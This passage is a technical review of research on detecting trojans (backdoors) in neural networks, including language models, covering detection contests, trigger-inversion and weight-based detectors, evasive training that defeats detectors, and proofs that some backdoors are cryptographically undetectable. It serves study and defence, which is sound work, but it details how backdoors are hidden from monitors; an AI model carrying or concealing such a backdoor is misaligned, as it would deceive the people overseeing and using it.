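H ≤ −(1 − δ)·log₂(1 − δ) − δ·log₂(δ / (C − 1))

Here C is the number of classes and δ is the share of images on which the trigger fails. With ten classes and a failure rate of 5%, the entropy is at most 0.44 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for labels spread evenly. A change that fools the model only on the image it was made for leaves most other images with their own labels, so the entropy stays high. A pattern that passes the test works as a trigger, but it may not be the one the attacker chose.

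Meta-classifiers must be trained on examples to predict a trojan's target label or trigger. For the 2022 challenge, Mazeika and colleagues altered MNTD to output a class or the corners of a rectangle instead of a suspicion score. *Cassandra* (2020) describes a detector with a second stage that predicts the target class. In *DISTIL*, Mirzaei (2025) used an image generator to produce candidate triggers, then used those to detect the trojan, identify its target label and repair the network.

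### Neural Cleanse and the target label

Mazeika, Zou and colleagues tested whether their evasive trojans also resisted this kind of analysis. According to *论文阅读笔记*, a set of reading notes in Chinese on their paper, Neural Cleanse identified the target label almost perfectly for standard trojans but with near-chance accuracy for evasive ones. The notes give no exact figures. They describe the result as unexpected, since the training was not designed to hide the label.

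The notes don't explain the drop, but the specificity term may. When an image carries a wrong trigger, the attacker trains the network to reproduce the output of the clean network it started from. Clean networks react slightly to patches of random pixels, and the trojaned copy learns to react the same way. Most small patterns should therefore push images towards the same classes as they do in the clean network, whichever class the attacker has chosen.

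In the earlier made-up network with five classes, the smallest patterns covered 15, 60, 70, 75 and 80 pixels, and the first class was the target. Suppose that specificity removes most of the patterns that could substitute for the trigger, and the smallest one the search now finds for the first class covers 65 pixels. Neural Cleanse would then identify the second class as the target, because its pattern covers only 60. The real trigger still works, so a better search might find a smaller pattern for the first class. This explanation is an inference from how the two methods work, and training evasive trojans without the specificity term would test it.

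### The target-label track

The 2022 challenge had a separate track for identifying target labels. It used 2,000 trojaned networks, of which 500 came with their target labels for training, 500 were for practice and 1,000 decided the ranking. The 2,000 networks were split evenly among four datasets: MNIST (10 classes), CIFAR-10 (10), CIFAR-100 (100) and the traffic signs (43). Random guessing would be right 10%, 10%, 1% and 2.3% of the time, which averages 5.8%.

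| Method | Target labels correct |
|---|---|
| HRI (first place) | 98.6% |
| PurdueRutgers (second) | 96.2% |
| Exness (third) | 95.5% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.7% |
| ABS | 41.6% |
| MNTD | 28.6% |
| Guessing | 5.8% |

Neural Cleanse's 55.7% is almost ten times the chance level, which is hard to reconcile with "almost at random". The average could hide large differences between datasets, since a method that was perfect on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but guessed on the other two would score 51%. The trojans may also have differed, because the full method includes a randomisation loss that the challenge's trojans probably lacked. This loss gives each network its own random direction in which summary statistics of its weights should move. Still, 55.7% is far below the near-perfect result on standard trojans, so the evasive training probably did hide the target label from Neural Cleanse to some extent.

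A small training set is a simpler explanation for MNTD's low score. The set held 125 networks per dataset, or about one example for each CIFAR-100 label and three for each traffic sign. That is too few for a meta-classifier that has to learn every label separately. Neural Cleanse and ABS avoid this problem because they apply the same search to every class.

The winners' scores show that the label was recoverable. HRI got 14 of the 1,000 networks wrong. Even if all 14 came from one dataset, it would have identified 94% of the labels there. PurdueRutgers and Exness were seven networks apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

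These contestants had labelled examples of trojans that the organisers had made the same way as those in the test set. The Final Round, which used NJUST's trojans, tested only detection, so it is unknown whether the winning methods would have identified the target labels of trojans made by someone else.

### Better searches

PurdueRutgers combined two later inversion methods, using K-Arm to choose which classes to search and PixelBackdoor to search them. Fully searching every class of every test network would have taken 40,750 searches, most of them for CIFAR-100. K-Arm, which Shen and colleagues published in 2021, reduces that number by trying each class briefly, then putting most of its remaining effort into those where the search is going well. PixelBackdoor, designed by Tao and colleagues, optimises the change to each pixel directly. It has no separate mask, so it avoids the multiplication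 of mask by pattern, where Neural Cleanse often gets stuck.

HRI and Exness also used trigger inversion, but Mazeika and colleagues don't separate its contribution from the teams' other techniques. Most winning entries used different methods for different datasets. PurdueRutgers's 96.2% is the best evidence that Neural Cleanse struggled largely because of its search, since the team relied on two methods from the same family as Neural Cleanse. Part of the improvement may have come from tuning on labelled networks, which also helps inversion methods.

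### Locating the trigger

Contestants did much less well at finding the trigger. Another track, also with 2,000 trojaned networks, asked for the position and shape of each patch. The patches were rectangles of randomly coloured pixels, and contestants did not have to reproduce the colours. The score was intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that the predicted and true masks share by the area that they cover together:

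IoU = shared area / combined area

If the true patch is 6 × 6 pixels and the predicted patch is the same size but shifted two pixels right and two pixels down, they share 16 pixels and together cover 36 + 36 − 16 = 56, so the IoU is 28.6%. A prediction that covered a whole 28 × 28 MNIST image would contain the patch but have an IoU of only 4.6%.

| Method | Average IoU |
|---|---|
| HRI (first place) | 28.4% |
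| PurdueRutgers (second) | 28.1% |
| Exness (third) | 11.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 6.6% |
| MNTD | 5.5% |

The winning score is thus about what a defender would get if every predicted 6 × 6 patch were off by two pixels both horizontally and vertically. It could also come from a mixture of good predictions and complete misses. Mazeika and colleagues write that the winner's masks overlapped the real ones most of the time, while MNTD's often did not. Exness identified 95.5% of the target labels but scored only 11.1% on triggers, so a method can identify a trojan's target label without locating its trigger.

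Neural Cleanse can return a pattern that works but has a low IoU because it is much smaller than the attacker's trigger. A pattern a tenth of the trigger's size scores at most 10%, even if it lies entirely inside the trigger and sets off the trojan every time. *论文阅读笔记* reports that Neural Cleanse and ABS located evasive triggers about as well as standard ones. This may be because their overlap with standard triggers was already low. MNTD and a detector based on weight statistics both did worse on the evasive trojans.

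If a network responds to a white square in any corner, a detector that finds the top-left square has found a real weakness, but it scores zero if the attacker used the bottom-right one. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can insert several triggers by accident, which makes a perfect IoU an unreasonable goal. They argue that the specificity training reduced this problem, but that training probably also makes the true trigger harder to find.

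### Unintended triggers in the 2023 challenge

The 2023 edition showed how large the gap between a working trigger and the attacker's trigger can be. It used openly available Pythia language models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model carried 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Contestants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. This reversed the usual problem, since a real defender would not normally know the attacker's targets.

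Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two measures that decided the ranking. One was how closely the model's output matched the target when it received a contestant's proposed trigger. The other, recall, measured resemblance to the real triggers. For a target with a set Y of real triggers and a set X of proposed ones, it was

Recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ over y in Y of [max over x in X of BLEU(x, y)]

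BLEU measures how many short sequences of words two texts have in common. Recall is the average BLEU score between each real trigger and the most similar proposal. A proposal earns partial credit for sharing a few words with a trigger, so a team can have a recall of 17% without finding 17% of the triggers.

On the smaller model, the winning team scored 98.7% for producing the targets and 16.7% for recall of the planted triggers. Sampling sentences similar to the known triggers, without examining the model, gave a recall of 14% to 17%. The winners could therefore make the model produce almost any target, but had learned little or nothing about the triggers the organisers had planted. Maloyan and colleagues call the other strings that produced the targets "unintended triggers".

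*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) attributes this gap to the enormous number of possible strings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If only one in 10³⁰ of them produced the target, there would still be about 10¹⁷ working triggers, and a search could stop at any of them. Maloyan also expects the gap to widen in larger models, but the figures come from a single model size and can't test that.

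The number of strings is only part of the explanation. When researchers started a search at a real trigger, small changes to it often made the target more likely, so a search that maximises that likelihood will move away from the real trigger. The organisers tried to correct this before the final phase, and real triggers did become harder to improve on, though not consistently.

Some of these strings may also have had nothing to do with the trojans. Maloyan and colleagues point out that such strings may exist even for language models without trojans. Running the same searches on the original Pythia would show how many targets it could be made to produce. Without that control, a string that makes a model produce a target is poor evidence of a trojan.

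### Recovering triggers from language models since then

Later experiments confirm that several inputs can set off the same trojan. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested fragments of a trigger made up of the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. A single token from the trigger set off the trojan about half the time in the smallest of three models.

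A fragment may be enough for a defender who wants to know whether a model is safe. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner on this basis that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target. It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise the examples that installed the trojan. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects the model's output, which often includes those examples. It then extracts recurring fragments and looks for ones that change the model's behaviour in characteristic ways, such as making its output unusually predictable. Finally, it tests the best candidates on ordinary prompts.

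The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with trojans that produce a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six trojans that make a model write insecure code. For one of those five, the recovered trigger worked but did not resemble the real one.

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the trojan not to respond to near misses, as in specificity training, but their results suggest this might not be enough to hide the trigger. Phi-4-mini responded less to fragments than the other two models, yet the scanner detected all 12 of its fixed-sentence trojans and recovered every trigger exactly. Llama-3.1-8B responded to fragments much more, but the scanner missed two of its 12 trojans and recovered its triggers less accurately. If a model outputs the exact trigger it has memorized, the scanner can find it even when similar strings don't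 activate the trojan. However, none of these models had specificity training, and the near misses used in that training might also appear in the output, making the real trigger harder to identify.

A trigger can also be a topic rather than a fixed string. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied models that gave a set reply whenever a prompt concerned a topic such as fruit. Starting from the reply, they searched for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce it. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features with readable descriptions, to see which concepts the change involved. The method worked on all three of their toy trojans, including one whose trigger the investigator did not know.

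The search failed in more realistic tests. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found changes that made the model give this warning, but the features involved had no clear connection to peanuts. As in the 2023 challenge, finding something that produced the behaviour did not reveal what normally caused it.

A search can also find phrases that resemble the trigger but don't activate the trojan. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that was applied to a model with the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. It ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the trojan. An analyst could still learn from them what the trigger was about and try variations by hand, whereas a program that accepts only working triggers would have discarded them all.

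## Do detectors recognise kinds of trojan they were not trained on?

In the Final Round of the 2022 challenge, detectors trained on the organisers' evasive trojans also found NJUST's, although the two methods may have been similar. Someone who buys a network usually has no examples of the supplier's method, so their detector may have to recognise trojans made differently from those it was trained on. Whether it can depends a good deal on what the attacker changed.

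### New triggers, same kind of training

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on several kinds of trojan that were missing from its shadow networks. The patches used in training covered at most 5 × 5 pixels, and most of the new triggers were much larger: an apple, a heart, a diagonal, marks in the corners and a watermark, all filled with random pixel values. Two other tests changed how the attacker inserted the trojan. In a parameter attack, the attacker takes a finished network, computes a trigger that suits it and retrains the network without the original data. In a latent attack, the trojan stays inactive until the buyer fine-tunes the network. Another test kept ordinary patches but trained the shadow networks on a different set of images.

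| What was new to MNTD | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary patches) | 99.8% | 92.0% |
| Trigger shape | 96.7% to 99.9% | 89.4% to 97.6% |
| Parameter attack | 99.99% | 98.9% |
| Latent attack | 99.1% | 92.8% |
| Different images for the shadow networks | 98.8% | 83.4% |

On CIFAR-10, four of the five new shapes were easier to detect than the patches used in training. Their size may explain this, since a larger trigger could have a larger effect on the network. The new shapes also differed less from MNTD's training examples than they appear to. About a fifth of its trojaned shadow networks had triggers covering the whole image, so most of the new shapes were between two sizes it had been trained on.

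MNTD did less well on unfamiliar architectures. Xu and colleagues took six common architectures for telling dogs from cats, trained the meta-classifier on five and tested it on the sixth. Its AUROC ranged from 81% to 90%, with only 64 shadow networks for each training architecture.

Changing the trigger's shape alters a trojan less than changing the training objective does. An attacker who replaces a square with a heart still trains the network to be accurate on clean images and to respond to the trigger. Neither goal penalises odd behaviour on MNTD's queries, so the side effects that MNTD has learned to recognise can survive the change of shape. An evasive objective is designed to remove those side effects. That is why MNTD could score above 96% on every new trigger shape on MNIST, but no higher than 73.9% on the organisers' evasive MNIST trojans, even after training on examples of them.

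MNTD did much worse in a later benchmark. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) tested it on eight attacks, including some that warp the image slightly or compute a different trigger for each image. Half of the networks were clean, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. MNTD averaged 58% on all-to-one trojans and 24% on all-to-all ones.

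The second figure, 24%, is suspiciously low. MNTD could have scored 50% by labelling every network clean, even though it would have missed every all-to-all trojan. To score 24%, it must have wrongly flagged more than half of the clean networks, and an unfamiliar trigger can't explain mistakes on networks that have no trigger. The threshold or the meta-classifier's training was probably poorly suited to these networks. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about new triggers, but it shows how far a detector's accuracy can fall when someone else applies it to other networks.

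### TrojAI's detectors outside their own round

TrojAI offers a broader test, because its contests changed from round to round. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, started the programme in 2020. In its final report, Reese and colleagues identify weight analysis and trigger inversion as the two main approaches. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference networks. Trigger inversion takes much more computing but was arguably more successful in the contests, especially as models grew.

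Inversion has an advantage when the attack is unfamiliar, because it searches for a working trigger and depends less on resemblance to past examples. It can also find triggers that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans", shortcuts that a network learns from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit one, but its presence doesn't show that the supplier did anything wrong.

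To test how specialised the detectors had become, the evaluators ran each detector from the second, third and fourth rounds, all on image classification, on networks from the other two. Many did badly outside their own round. One team's detectors did well in the third round but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, improved with experience. Its second-round detectors failed on fourth-round networks, while some of its fourth-round detectors also worked well on the second round and reasonably well on the third. By then the team had seen all three kinds of network, so this shows that one detector can cover several known distributions, but it is weaker evidence that a detector would work on a distribution the team had never seen.

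Transferring a technique to another type of data was even harder. Reese and colleagues report that techniques for images often failed on language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt them even when the general idea stayed the same.

### Which trojans the good detectors missed

A detector with a good average score can still miss most trojans of a particular kind, and a real attacker could choose to make only that kind. The TrojAI evaluators looked for such weaknesses with a sensitivity analysis, normally including only detectors with an AUROC of at least 85% and a cross-entropy below 0.5. For each detector, they trained a decision tree that used a network's known properties, such as its architecture and trigger, to predict whether the detector would judge it correctly. They then used Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much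 each property shifted the detector's accuracy.

For the fourth round, this covered 14 detectors from two teams and 288 networks.

| Property of the network | Average shift in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Share of training data carrying the trigger | 8.4 |
| Having a single trigger (one team only) | 8.1 |
| Number of classes | 5.4 |
| Number of training epochs | 4.1 and 4.7 (the two teams) |
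| Probability of rain in the images | 3.7 |
| Probability of fog in the images | 2.4 |
| Architecture | 0.5 |

Networks were harder to judge if they finished training after few epochs (passes through the training data) or if their trojans worked less reliably. The number of classes had opposite effects on the two teams' results, so its influence probably reflects their methods more than the difficulty of the networks.

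Shapley values of this kind give the size of an effect but not its direction, and the report is inconsistent about the direction of the largest effect. The analysis finds that trojans are harder to detect when more of the training data carries the trigger, but the conclusion to the same round lists lower shares as the difficult case. The rain and fog results are also doubtful because the networks were unevenly spread over those settings. About 300 networks are a tiny sample of the roughly 900 million combinations of properties that the round allowed.

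Detectors in the eleventh round had a clearer weakness. The analysis covered 96 detectors from six teams, with an average AUROC of 92%. But accuracy was more than 20% lower on trojaned networks without an Instagram trigger, which is a photo filter applied to the whole image. A higher learning rate, meaning larger steps in training, lowered accuracy by another 3% on average. All these networks came from the range the contest was designed to cover, so the detectors had weaknesses even before anyone tried to exploit them.

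Reese and colleagues also discuss attackers who adapt, mainly in their chapter on removing trojans. They warn that these attackers easily break defences based on rules of thumb, and question how far defenders can rely on trojaned examples when attackers don't disclose their triggers or methods.

### Same trigger, different training

The TrojAI analysis found weak spots among existing networks. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) created them deliberately, without adding an evasive objective, by changing only how intensely a language model trained on the doctored examples. "Conservative" training used fewer doctored examples and smaller steps, and stopped once the trojan worked often enough. "Aggressive" training used larger steps and continued long after the model had learned the trigger.

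They tested three detectors. Two of them, DBS and PICCOLO, use trigger inversion adapted to text. The third was a meta-classifier of the kind that won the 2022 challenge. It was trained on summary statistics of each layer's weights from 100 models trained with typical settings, half of them trojaned.

The main experiment used RoBERTa-Base, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews or hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence or an unusual grammatical structure, which made 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. Conservative and aggressive training each made trojans harder to detect in 12 combinations, though not always the same 12. Some detection rates could not fall much because PICCOLO found almost none of the ordinary trojans in the film-review models.

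The next table shows the share of trojaned models with other architectures that each detector caught. The Electra and RoBERTa-Large models classified hate speech and had a sentence as the trigger, while the Llama models classified film reviews and had a single word as the trigger.

| Model | Detector | Ordinary | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-Base | DBS | 55% | 17% | 48% |
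| Electra-Base | PICCOLO | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Electra-Base | Weight statistics | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | DBS | 44% | 21% | 47% |
| RoBERTa-Large | PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-Large | Weight statistics | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Weight statistics | 77% | 17% | 7% |

Conservative training defeats inversion by raising the classification error at the real trigger, so a search could find that trigger and still reject it. In one case that Yan and colleagues examined, the error was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training. The method also weakens the trojan. In the main experiment, conservative trojans worked between 74% and 91% of the time, so none would have met the 97% that the 2022 challenge required.

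Aggressive training does not have this drawback, and most trojans trained this way worked every time. Much like specificity training, it makes the model respond to the exact trigger and ignore near misses, so a search that relies on gradual improvements has nothing to guide it.

The weight-based detector missed aggressive trojans even though their weights were much further from a clean model's than those of ordinary trojans. They were more abnormal than anything in the detector's training set, so the rule it had learned did not cover them. Adding aggressively trained examples to the training set, as Yan and colleagues suggest, would probably fix this particular failure, but the attacker could then vary something else.

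These results are detection rates at fixed thresholds, so some of the detectors might still have ranked the trojaned models above clean ones. That ranking would not help a defender who has only one suspect model.

### Learning only from clean networks

If aggressive trojans look abnormal, a detector trained only on clean networks might catch them without assumptions about the attacker's method. But it could also flag a clean network that an honest supplier trained for a long time, and this approach has not always worked even on ordinary trojans.

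Xu and colleagues tested whether MNTD could detect trojans when all its shadow networks were clean. It scored at least 94% on trojans in electricity-meter classifiers, but only 62% on MNIST patches and no better than chance on blended MNIST triggers. They left the reason to future work. One likely reason is that trojaned examples not only teach MNTD's classifier to separate trojaned networks from clean ones, but also steer its queries towards the behaviour that a trojan changes. Without those examples, the queries may pick up differences unrelated to trojans.

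MIST narrows the problem by comparing a network with its earlier version. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, designed it for an organisation that fine-tunes a clean network on new data it cannot fully check. The detector learns how much benign fine-tuning normally changes a network, then flags updates that don't fit the pattern.

The defender first splits the original clean data in two, trains a network on one half and fine-tunes it on the other. Pasini and colleagues repeated this 15 times. For each class, MIST collects the values inside a late layer, before the layer's final non-linear step, for all the clean test images that the network assigns to that class. It turns these values into a histogram and measures how far the histogram moved during fine-tuning. A new update gets the same treatment, which produces a list x with one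 distance per class. MIST then calculates

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the average list from the honest updates and Σ describes how the distances vary together. The result is large when the update is unusual compared with the normal variation.

Suppose two classes have distances that vary independently. Honest updates move the first class's histogram by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the second's by 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A new update moves them by 0.18 and 0.25, which is four standard deviations above average for the first class and one for the second. D² is therefore 16 + 1 = 17. If honest distances follow a normal distribution, D² would exceed 13.8 for only one honest update in a thousand, so MIST flags the new update.

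Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on eight standard attacks and four image datasets. It detected 286 of 320 trojaned updates and flagged none of the 40 clean ones. Its overall accuracy was 95%, compared with 75% for FeatureRE, 73% for ABS and 64% for Neural Cleanse, but only MIST had access to the earlier clean network. MIST did worst on the face dataset, where it detected 57 of 80 trojans.

The detector also became less reliable as its reference became outdated. After one extra round of benign fine-tuning, it wrongly flagged six of the 40 clean networks. A defender with new clean data could correct for this by measuring normal changes again.

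The assumptions exclude the usual supply-chain attack, where the buyer receives a finished network and has no trusted earlier version. The experiments also used the attacks' default settings and did not test an attacker who knew about MIST. Such an attacker could add the histogram distances to the training loss. The organisers' method in the 2022 challenge already keeps a trojaned network close to its clean starting point, which might reduce the changes that MIST measures. However, D² also rises when an update changes the network too little, so the attacker would have to be careful. In the example, moving the first histogram by 0.02 would be as suspicious as moving it by 0.18.

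### Testing the network on images it should not recognise

Mirzaei, Ansari and their co-authors built TRODO, a detector that needs no earlier version of the network. It relies on what they call "blind spots", regions where a trojaned network confidently recognises images unlike anything in its clean training data. They argue that overfitting to a trigger distorts the network's boundaries and creates these regions, whatever the trigger looks like.

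TRODO starts with images outside the network's normal range, such as clean photographs that have been heavily distorted. A classifier should be unsure about these. The detector makes small changes to each image that raise the network's confidence as much as possible, and averages the increase:

S = average of [c(x*) − c(x)]

Here c is the probability that the network gives to its most likely class, x is the distorted image, and x* is the same image after the changes. If a clean ten-class network's confidence rises from 10% to 50%, S is 0.4. If the same amount of change raises a trojaned network's confidence from 10% to 80%, S is 0.7. The defender uses their own clean network to set the allowed amount of change and the threshold.

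On the same eight attacks that had defeated MNTD, TRODO's accuracy was 91% for all-to-one trojans and 88% for all-to-all ones. With substitute images in place of clean images from the network's own task, it scored 79% on both. For CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was 79% when the substitutes were pictures of clothing and 97% when they were photographs much like those in CIFAR-10.

TRODO also remained accurate on networks that had undergone adversarial training, which made other detectors less accurate. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly even after someone has altered them slightly to fool it. For all-to-one trojans, it reduced MMBD's accuracy from 79% to 62%, but TRODO's only from 91% to 87%. Mirzaei and colleagues explain that this training protects a network on familiar images but leaves it vulnerable on unfamiliar ones, which TRODO uses.

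It did less well on TrojAI's networks, with an accuracy of 77% to 86% in the five early image classification rounds that Mirzaei and colleagues tested, and only 61% in the eleventh round. The contestants' better detectors had an average AUROC of 92% in that round. Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, but the gap suggests how much labelled examples help when the defender can get them.

Unlike MIST, TRODO has been tested against two attackers who knew how it worked. One trained the trojaned network to be less confident on normal images and more confident on unfamiliar ones, which should leave less room for confidence to rise. The other tried to make the network's output the same before and after the detector's changes.

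| Attacker | Accuracy, all-to-one | Accuracy, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of TRODO | 90.7% | 87.5% |
| Equalises confidence | 85.3% | 82.7% |
| Targets the rise in confidence | 87.1% | 75.9% |

Mirzaei and colleagues credit the random distortions, which make it hard for the attacker to prepare for the exact images that the defender will use. But their printed formula for the second attack has the wrong sign, so minimising it would push the two outputs further apart, the opposite of its stated purpose. If they ran the attack with that formula, it was weaker than intended. Specificity training might be a more serious threat. TRODO works best when small changes can produce something close enough to the trigger to raise the network's confidence, and this would happen less often with a trojan that doesn't respond to near matches.

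## Can a trojan be hidden from every efficient detector?

An experiment can only show that a trojan evades the detectors it was tested against, but a mathematical proof can cover every efficient detector, including those nobody has built yet. Cryptographers similarly prove that no practical program can break a cipher unless it can also solve a problem they believe is hard. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to trojans. The main question is when such a proof applies to a network.

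### What a proof of undetectability covers

The attacker's procedure produces a trojaned network and a secret key that activates the trojan. The trojan is undetectable if no efficient program can tell whether a network came from this procedure or from honest training. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

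A detector's advantage is the absolute difference between the share of trojaned networks it flags and the share of clean networks it flags. A detector that flags 56% of trojaned networks and 44% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.12. Reversing its classifications leaves the advantage unchanged, so by this measure an attacker gains nothing by making trojaned networks look cleaner than clean ones. If a detector's advantage is at most 0.01 at every threshold, its AUROC is between 49% and 51%.

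These proofs cover every efficient detector, whether unchanged, refitted, held out or newly built. They hold even if the defender knows the attack's method and uses it to make any number of labelled examples. They concern specific constructions, unlike Sahabandu and colleagues' proposition about min-max training, which described an optimum that real training may never reach.

However, the guarantee depends on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard, and it holds only relative to a particular kind of clean network. It is also asymptotic, which means that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but the guarantee may not give a figure for a network of any particular size.

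### Digital signatures can hide the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a supplier to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest supplier could sell applicants a small change to their details that guarantees approval, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

Their first construction works with any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The trojaned network treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the network outputs the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. An ordinary input has practically no chance of containing a valid signature.

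Trigger inversion cannot find this trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even someone with the full weights cannot efficiently find any input on which the trojaned network and the original differ. Seeing triggered inputs that the attacker has already used doesn't help find new ones, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

The trojan's presence is much less well hidden. The construction does not try to conceal the signature check, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, consider it easy to discover by inspecting the weights. The proof of undetectability therefore covers only black-box detectors such as MNTD, which run the network without looking inside it, and not trained weight classifiers. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers. The main drawback was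 the computing needed to process the signatures.

### Random weights can hide the trojan itself

White-box undetectability is stronger because the detector also has access to every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved it with a much simpler kind of network, which has one hidden layer of fixed random weights and trains only the output stage. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on unmodified data but tampers with the random numbers so that the hidden layer contains a secret direction.

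In one version, each hidden neuron computes a cosine. Adding the secret to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(a + π) = −cos(a), this flips the sign of every hidden value, which changes the classifier's output. Distinguishing the tampered weights from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie post-quantum cryptography. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements this version.

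Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can easily steal the secret by subtracting one version from the other, then reuse the difference. More seriously, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the secret can efficiently outperform the attacker who has it. An undetectable trojan is of little use if an ordinary adversarial example, a small change computed to fool a clean network, works better.

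Their own construction gives the attacker a provable advantage and can be part of a deep network. Its first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses n input values to m, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The attacker arranges to know a secret change that barely affects the network's output when added to any input. Honest networks of this type also have such changes, but nobody can find them efficiently.

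The guarantee therefore holds even against detectors with unlimited computing time. A detector's greatest possible advantage is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so it is small when the first layer compresses the input heavily. But this attack makes the network treat two different inputs alike, rather than sending triggered inputs to a target label.

It is harder to guarantee that a trojan can be hidden in an ordinary deep classifier. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) obtained a white-box guarantee for a broader class of networks by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program's code without changing what it does. As Bogdanov and colleagues point out, the method is far from practical, and the honest networks must contain scrambled code too. A buyer who expected a normally trained network would find both the honest and the trojaned networks strange.

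### From random weights to pretrained classifiers

With random weights, the defender knows exactly what distribution an honest supplier would draw from, but nobody has an exact description of the distribution that normal training produces. Choudhary and colleagues therefore create their own clean reference distribution by adding a little random noise to some of the final weights of a clean pretrained classifier. The trojaned network receives the same kind of noise plus a hidden signal that responds to the trigger.

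The proof uses a game in which a coin toss decides whether the detector receives a noisy reference network or a trojaned one. The detector is given all the weights, the attack's method and the distribution of the data, but not the trigger, the target label or the attacker's random choices. It then classifies the network as reference or trojaned.

Winning this game should be as hard as a problem called Sparse PCA. (PCA, or principal component analysis, is a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most.) Take ten points with 512 coordinates each. Either every coordinate is pure random noise, or the points are also more spread out along one secret direction that involves only 22 of the coordinates. The task is to tell which. In symbols, each point y comes from one of two normal distributions:

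N(0, I) or N(0, I + θ·v·vᵀ)

Here I stands for equal variation in all directions, v is the secret direction, and θ is the extra variance along it. There are about 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 coordinates out of 512, so a program can't check them all.

If θ is large, though, the extra spread is obvious without a search. For t points with d coordinates, k of which matter, the assumption is that no efficient program succeeds when θ grows more slowly than

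k·√(log d / t)

More points make the task easier, so an attacker who reused one secret direction in many networks would weaken the protection.

The evidence that Sparse PCA is hard comes from another problem, the planted clique. Suppose coin tosses decide which pairs among n people know each other, and someone then hides a group of k people who all know one another. When k is much smaller than √n, nobody knows an efficient way to detect the group. An efficient solution to Sparse PCA, in the relevant range, would also detect it.

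Choudhary and colleagues then show how to turn any successful detector into a solution to Sparse PCA. Let w be the weights leading to one neuron in the clean network, and τ the standard deviation of the noise. For each point y, replace w with

w + τ·y

This produces a noisy reference if the points are pure noise, and a trojaned network if they contain a secret direction. The detector's output therefore solves the Sparse PCA problem with the same advantage. If no efficient program can do that, no efficient detector can exist. When the attack alters several layers, the proof switches them from clean to trojaned one at a time and adds up the advantages, each of which tends to zero.

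The same argument would imply that no efficient method can recover a working trigger or name the target label more often than chance. A method that recovered a working trigger would distinguish the two kinds of network, because the trigger could be tested and the noisy reference should have none. A method that named the target label more often than chance would also distinguish them, because its answers on a clean reference could not depend on a label the attacker had never used there.

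The proof doesn't quite match the actual attack. The reduction draws the signal's strength at random for each class, whereas the attack assigns the strongest signal to the target label. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a detector can't exploit this difference without knowing the secret direction. That is plausible, but the reduction as written doesn't establish it.

### Is a noisy network a fair stand-in for a clean one?

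Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy reference is not a naturally occurring network. The proof shows that a detector cannot distinguish the trojaned network from a version with added noise, but it does not show that a detector cannot distinguish the trojaned network from one with untouched weights.

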